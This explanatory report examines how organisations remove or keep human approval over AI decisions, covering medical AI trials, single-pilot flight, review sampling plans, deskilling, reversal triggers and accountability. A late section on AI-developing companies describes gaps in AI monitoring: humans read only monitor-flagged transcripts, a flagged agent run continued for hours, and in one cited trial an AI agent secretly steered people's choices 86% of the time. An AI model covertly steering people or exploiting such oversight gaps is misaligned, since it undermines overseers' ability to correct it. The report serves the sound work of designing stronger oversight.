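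In response to the criticism, Utah set up a working group with the board and added an independent evaluation to the pilot, which the original plan had lacked. In November 2026 the state also published a draft law that would define "meaningful review" of an AI's clinical decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a clinician would have to evaluate each patient's result before it took effect, with enough time and information to reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. Under that definition, phases two and three would have no meaningful review, so Doctronic could run them only under a special agreement with the state.

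### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed only one reader. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist still decided whether to call each woman back for more tests.

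Researchers led from Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakened Anthropic's comparison of approval modes in ordinary use.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up of the women. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some are new, but others were there at the screening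 and the readers missed them.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women wrongly called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers at screening. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't establish that the AI procedure reduces them. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the target the researchers had set in advance. If the true difference were an 18% increase, removing readers would mean about 3 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

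Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, of which 53 were invasive and 23 were early cancers that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. But the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) over the next two years. Many of the additional 76 might have been found at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused illness, and treating those harms patients without benefiting them. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

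It also changed two things at once. One radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms, and that radiologist had an AI that marked suspicious areas. The results support making both changes together, but not removing the second radiologist alone. They come from fairly experienced radiologists in one Swedish region, using one AI system and one make of mammography equipment. Results might differ at a clinic with newly trained staff, or at the same clinic ten years later if its radiologists had come to depend on the AI's marks.

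A lone radiologist may also hesitate to overrule the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was used and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleeding. Fear of such a verdict could lead a radiologist to call back every woman whose mammogram the AI flags. This wasn't a large problem in MASAI, where the share of women wrongly called back rose only slightly, but clinics in a country with more lawsuits should check for it.

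### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some software goes further and removes the only radiologist from some readings. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which may issue a final report on a chest X-ray by itself when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist, so it can't diagnose a patient alone.

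In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the AI tool ChestLink on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. They treated specialist chest radiologists' readings as the correct answers and compared both ChestLink's results and the hospitals' original reports with them.

The specialists found 1,100 abnormal X-rays, and the AI would have cleared 10 of them, a miss rate of 0.9%. Among the 617 with a critical abnormality, it missed one. The radiologists who wrote the original reports missed 27.7% of the abnormal X-rays and 6.5% of the critical ones. That comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a radiologist may leave out an old scar that doesn't matter to the patient.

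The AI kept its miss rate low by being cautious, clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%). It would therefore have saved a radiologist less than a tenth of all readings. Including the 10 abnormal X-rays it cleared by mistake, it would have issued 130 reports alone, of which 7.7% would have been wrong. This share is much higher than the 0.9% miss rate because nearly three-quarters of these hospital patients had something abnormal. In a clinic where only 10% did, the same AI would clear about 253 of every 1,000 X-rays and be wrong about one of them. An approval to clear normal X-rays should therefore specify which patients it covers as well as what the software may report.

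Miss rates also don't show how serious the misses are. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested a different commercial AI on X-rays from 1,961 patients. They set it to catch 87.2% of the abnormal X-rays, the same share as the original reports. At that setting, the AI critically missed 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Radiologists probably did better because they knew why the patient had come. When set more cautiously, to catch 99.9% of abnormal X-rays, the AI could still clear 24.5% of the normal ones.

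Both studies looked back at X-rays that a radiologist had already reported. No patient was sent home because of the AI's answer, and the researchers didn't measure how many would have come to harm. The specialists judged the AI's answers by looking at the images, so a "normal" would count as correct even if the patient had a tumour too faint for them to see. A hospital that plans to stop having radiologists read these X-rays would need to follow patients for long enough to find such tumours.

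### One pilot at the controls during cruise

Large airliners have two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry a third or fourth so that others can rest. Manufacturers proposed a cheaper arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations, in which a flight would carry only two pilots. During cruise, the level part of the flight, one could rest while the other flew alone with the help of automation.

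Leaving one pilot alone at the controls would remove the cross-check between two pilots. Normally, one pilot flies while the other monitors, reads back changes and speaks up when something looks wrong. If the pilot flying enters the wrong altitude, the monitoring pilot may notice before the aircraft leaves its assigned level.

*Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations – Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, a study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), assessed whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. No airline carried passengers this way for the study. In 2025, EASA announced the conclusion that an equivalent level of safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpit designs.

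The weaker cross-check was only one reason against leaving one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. The lone pilot might become drowsy or fall ill, and the aircraft would need to detect this and wake the colleague. Someone woken from deep sleep can be slow and confused for several minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. The lone pilot would also need to use the toilet. Each of these problems affects both how likely a mistake is and what happens after it. A computer could compare an altitude entry with the flight plan, but it would only partly replace a second person who can take over the aircraft.

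EASA required evidence that having one pilot at the controls would be no less safe than having two, as in a non-inferiority test, and the evidence fell short. This conclusion is not a measured accident rate, and it doesn't establish that flying with one pilot at the controls is dangerous in every possible cockpit. Future cockpits might detect a sick pilot and cross-check more of the crew's actions, but EASA is now looking first at using such technology to help two pilots.

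### Baselines, outcomes and evaluators

The Swedish trial provides the best evidence because it measured the old and new arrangements at the same time and then followed the patients.

| Case | Measured baseline | What the evaluators measured | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | None for ordinary renewals | Physicians' agreement with the AI, and reported incidents | Doctronic's physicians; the state has started an independent evaluation |
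| MASAI | A randomly assigned group with two readers | Interval cancers, as well as cancers found and workload | University researchers |
| Chest X-rays | The hospitals' original reports on the same X-rays | Abnormalities missed, but no harm to patients | Hospital researchers |
| One pilot in cruise | Two-pilot flying as the standard, without a trial on airline flights | Hazards and whether anyone could show equivalent safety | Researchers working for the regulator |

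MASAI also gave the AI the least authority of these cases, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. It did not test an AI agent that approves requests alone, so it is not evidence for using one. None of these results shows what happened to patients or passengers after the last human check was removed.

Utah could get much better evidence at a modest cost by randomly assigning eligible requests either to the AI or to a physician with the patient's full record, then comparing serious drug problems over the next three months. If 1% of patients have such a problem with either method, a trial with about 1,225 requests in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a rate more than one percentage point higher with the AI. The total of 2,450 requests is only slightly more than Doctronic received in nine months, although not all of those would qualify.

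A trial like this wouldn't work for airliners, because crashes are too rare to compare. Researchers could instead introduce errors in a simulator, such as a wrong altitude or a faulty instrument, and compare how often a single pilot and a two-pilot crew catch them. The catch rates for each kind of error would be evidence on whether automation can do the monitoring pilot's job.

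## Monitoring the change and putting approvals back

In the last phase of Utah's prescribing pilot, physicians will review only 5% to 10% of the AI's renewals each month. Reviewing a sample takes much less work than approving every case, but a small sample contains few mistakes. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most 67 a month on average. If 1% of them were wrong and physicians reviewed 10%, they would find about one wrong renewal every 15 months.

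### A sampling plan for 1,000 approvals a month

Suppose a large operator's agent approves 1,000 routine maintenance requests a month, each approval has a 1% chance of being wrong, and people review a random 10%. About ten approvals a month will be wrong, and the reviewers, who check 100, can expect to find one of them. In about 37% of months (0.99^100), they will find none.

| Errors found in a month | Chance if 1% of approvals are wrong | Chance if 2% are wrong |
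|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 13% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 60% |

Even if the error rate doubled, the reviewers would find one error or none in 40% of months. Combining six months of reviews makes a doubling easier to detect. In that time they check 600 approvals, and should find about 6 errors at the old rate and 12 at the doubled rate. If the operator investigates whenever the reviewers find ten or more errors, it will detect a doubling about three-quarters of the time and raise a false alarm about 8% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. By then, however, an agent with the doubled error rate will have given about 120 wrong approvals.

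These figures assume that reviewers recognise every wrong approval they see. If they recognise only half, they will find no errors in 61% of months. The operator can test this assumption by planting errors in the sample. Like approvers, reviewers need records that the agent didn't choose.

A 10% sample is too small for the company with 40 fuel depots. The company handles 400 requests a year, so at a 1% error rate its reviewers would find one error every two and a half years. Reviewing all 400 at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours a year, which is manageable.

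### Reviewing the dangerous jobs more often

If reviewers choose approvals at random, most of those they check will be for jobs where a mistake would do little harm. Suppose 50 of the operator's 1,000 monthly approvals are for work near flammable liquids, where a wrong approval does £50,000 of harm on average, and a wrong approval among the other 950 does £2,000 on average. If 1% of each kind are wrong, the expected harm is £500 per approval for work near flammable liquids and £20 for each of the others.

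A random 10% sample would include about 5 of the 50 dangerous jobs. For the same effort, the operator could review all 50 and a random 50 of the rest. The review would then cover approvals with £26,000 of expected harm a month, instead of £4,400.

The operator should still review some ordinary jobs, because dangerous jobs may have been misclassified as ordinary. The operator should sort jobs using a fixed list of equipment rather than let the agent sort them, because an agent that misjudges a job might also label it ordinary.

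Reviewers also have to keep the results for the two groups separate. If they find three errors among the 50 dangerous jobs and none among the 50 ordinary ones, the error rate for the combined sample is 3%. But the rate for dangerous jobs is 6%, and the best estimate for all 1,000 approvals is 0.3%.

Dangerous jobs also need a quick review, preferably on the same day, so that someone can still stop the work. But if the crew has to wait for the review, the operator has put the approval step back.

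### Other signs of trouble

Other measures can reveal a problem sooner than sampling, but each also has innocent explanations.

| Measure | What may have gone wrong | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refers fewer requests to people | It approves requests that it used to refer | Technicians fill in the form better |
| People override the agent more often | Its decisions have got worse | A new supervisor is stricter |
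| People never override it | Nobody is looking | Its decisions are sound |
| Staff report more near misses, such as arriving with a valid permit and finding the valve open | The agent relies on wrong records | Staff have just had training in reporting |
| Different cases arrive | The agent meets equipment that nobody tested it on | It is the season for major maintenance |

A change in the mix of requests can raise the error rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.5% of requests about familiar equipment and 5% of those about a new type of valve. If the new valve's share of requests grows from 5% to 20%, the overall error rate nearly doubles, from 0.7% to 1.4%. People may also adapt to the agent. A technician who learns that it refers two-day repairs to a person may submit several six-hour repairs instead.

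Counting the agent's refusals isn't enough to tell whether it works well. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode, treats the blocks in Gusto's sessions as evidence that the check works, but someone would have to review a sample of those blocks to know how many were right. A manager at Garner Health, another of the companies, said it would be very dangerous to let employees build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do).

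### Losing the skill to approve

An operator that wants to put an approval step back needs people who still have the skills to carry it out. Some direct evidence on how AI affects those skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began in late 2021 to use AI to spot growths. The AI ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they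 examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI may not have caused all of the fall in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a source of hypotheses, and the review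 *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) also treats the result as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

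| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. But their trial could have missed a small loss, partly because some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Those doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

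A steady detection rate can also be misleading. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal Endoscopy, discusses a three-year Japanese study in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI didn't decline. But doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. An operator that tracks its approvers' skill should therefore keep a separate count of the serious faults they catch.

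In all these studies, the doctors kept examining patients themselves. If an agent takes over a maintenance supervisor's check, the supervisor may stop doing it entirely, so the loss could be greater, though none of the studies tested this.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that a shift in skills is harmful only if institutions fail to preserve what people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Europe's endoscopy society has also published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers maintaining competence as well as acquiring it.

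Real requests alone would not give the fuel company's supervisors enough practice at catching faulty ones. Each depot's supervisor sees about ten requests a year, so if 1% are faulty, they would see one every ten years. Practice sessions with seeded errors can give them far more faulty requests to work on. The company could also set up a rota of six supervisors who decide a fifth of all requests before seeing the agent's answer. Each would handle about 13 a year, slightly more than a supervisor did before the change. Supervisors outside the rota would lose practice, so the company would have to rely on those six if it switched the agent off.

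Each year, the company should measure the supervisors' unaided catch rate again and compare it with the original 80%. If the rate has fallen to 60%, putting the approval back will restore less protection than the company expects.

### The decisions that people keep

Even where people keep the most serious decisions, they may only be confirming what an agent proposes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at companies that use AI agents to develop new AI. Apollo Research published the report in November to persuade governments to require more disclosure, and it covers AI research, not industrial plants. It uses "Handoff" to mean gradually delegating the whole research process to agents.

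The report divides that delegation into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decision-making includes authorisation, which is the approval of steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. According to the report, agents already do most of the work and AI monitors do most of the reviewing, while people still authorise the most consequential steps. At a fuel depot, replacing the switch is work, checking a sample of the agent's approvals is review, and the process safety engineer's signature is authorisation. A depot that used software to check the sample would be delegating review, even if the engineer still signed.

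People review less than 0.01% of what the agents do, according to Pistillo and colleagues. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

The 50 transcripts reviewed each week come from the ones that the monitors flagged, so they can't show what the monitors missed. This is a bigger problem than the small percentage, because 50 random transcripts a week would add up to 2,600 a year, enough to detect common faults. An industrial operator would make the same mistake if its reviewers read only the requests that the agent had referred.

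Pistillo and colleagues propose testing whether people exercise real judgement by giving them deliberately flawed agent proposals and measuring the share they override. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. Their report also cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

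The operator should also record how many sound proposals the person refuses, as when testing an agent. It will need to combine results over time, because if an engineer overrides 9 of 12 flawed proposals in a year, their true override rate could be from about 43% to 95%.

Another proposed measure is how long people take to deal with a problem after the agent's action. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A tank that was 20 minutes from full would have overflowed long before the run ended.

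### Amazon's "controlled friction"

In March 2026, news reports claimed that, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon had started requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes they made with the help of AI. Amazon denied that there was any such new requirement, both to Fortune (2026) and in its own statement.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares the Financial Times's account of incidents at Amazon with the company's own. The newspaper reported four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. It also reported that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, before someone deleted the reference. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the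 incident involving the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

Amazon may still have slowed changes in general. According to Roytburg, senior vice president Dave Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site in an internal note. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures were temporary and covered about 335 critical systems. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, which concerns approvals specifically for engineers using AI. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which excerpts a Business Insider report, adds that some failures happened because a rule requiring two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed.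 Where people had bypassed the rule, Amazon needed to enforce it more than it needed to add a new approval.

The outages led to lost orders rather than deaths, and the reports include no figures on whether the extra friction reduced outages. But two features of the reported plan would suit a plant. It covered the most critical systems, whether or not AI was involved, and it had an end date. A senior engineer's approval might not have prevented the wiki mistake, because the senior engineer could have read the same outdated page.

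### Deciding in advance when to go back

An operator should agree on the triggers for reversal before the agent starts work, because managers will find reasons to wait once they depend on the time it saves. The large operator with 1,000 approvals a month might use these:

| Trigger | What happens immediately | Before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The software issues a permit outside the agent's limits | People decide every request at every site | Someone finds and closes the gap in the software |
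| Reviewers find ten or more wrong approvals in half a year | People decide the kinds of request that went wrong | The agent passes new tests on those kinds |
| A wrong approval contributes to a near miss | People decide requests about that type of equipment | Someone outside the project investigates |
| Nobody has reviewed the sample for two months | The agent stops approving requests | Reviewers clear the backlog |

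The last trigger is needed because monitoring can lapse without visibly affecting the work. Anyone on shift should also be able to switch the agent off without asking permission, but only the risk owner should be able to switch it back on. The reasoning is the same as for stop-work authority.

Switching off the agent doesn't cancel the permits it has already issued. The shift supervisor has to pause the open jobs that might share the fault, leave the equipment in a safe state and have someone recheck their permits. Reviewers should then search past approvals for the same mistake, since an alarm disabled last month may still be off.

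The manual route must also be able to handle the work. If 1,000 requests arrive in a month of 160 working hours, that is 6.25 an hour. One approver who takes ten minutes per request can handle only 6 an hour, so the queue would keep growing. Two approvers would answer requests in about 14 minutes on average. An operator that has cut its approvers to one can't safely return to manual approval without delaying less urgent jobs.

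To detect this before an emergency, the operator could switch the agent off for one shift each quarter and have people decide every request, including a few with deliberate errors. The operator should record how long people wait for a decision and how many of the errors the approvers stop. Some tests should come without warning, and some at night, when a trained approver may be harder to find.

The operator should review automatic approvals again after some changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new version of the model should go back to shadow running. Changes to the plant are easier to miss, because the team that adds a second pipe to a tank may not know that an agent's limits were set for a tank with only one. The operator could keep a list of the facts that each automatic approval relies on, and require anyone proposing a change to check it as part of management of change. Changes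 to procedures need the same check. If another department drops a step that used to correct the agent's mistakes, the agent's approvals become more dangerous even though its error rate is the same.

### Who answers for a wrong approval

An investigator can ask an engineer why they wrongly approved a request, but if an agent wrongly approved it, no person may have looked at it. Sánchez describes accountability for medical decision support as spread across developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it, whereas an identified clinician is accountable for an unaided decision.

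The licence holder or employer usually answers to the regulator. Buying an AI agent is unlikely to transfer that responsibility to its supplier, just as a US airline remains primarily responsible for its aircraft when it contracts out their maintenance. The supplier may owe the operator compensation, depending on the contract and the country's law.

Inside the company, responsibility should follow from what each person could control.

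| Cause of the wrong approval | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The limits allowed a job that was too dangerous | The risk owner who approved the limits |
| The permit software failed to enforce the limits | The manager responsible for that software |
| The agent used an outdated record | Whoever maintains the record, and whoever let the agent rely on it |
| The supplier changed the model without notice | The supplier, under its contract, and the manager who should have checked for changes |
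| A trigger was reached and the agent kept running | The manager who left it on |

Staff on shift should answer only for what they saw and had the power to stop. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens" when using auto mode. That is reasonable for this engineer, who chooses the mode and switches to manual approval for work on live systems, but it would be unfair to a shift supervisor who can't change the agent's limits.

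Companies can also disagree about what counts as the cause. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a user's mistake in setting access controls, not its AI tool, for a December 2025 disruption to one of its cloud services. Even if that is right, an investigator would want to know who gave the tool that access and why nothing limited it. Amazon was both supplier and operator, but when these are separate companies, the answer could decide which of them pays.

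Each automatic approval should include a record of the model's version, the limits in force, the name of the person who approved those limits and the documents the agent used. Without this record, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the fault lay in the limits, the model or an outdated drawing.
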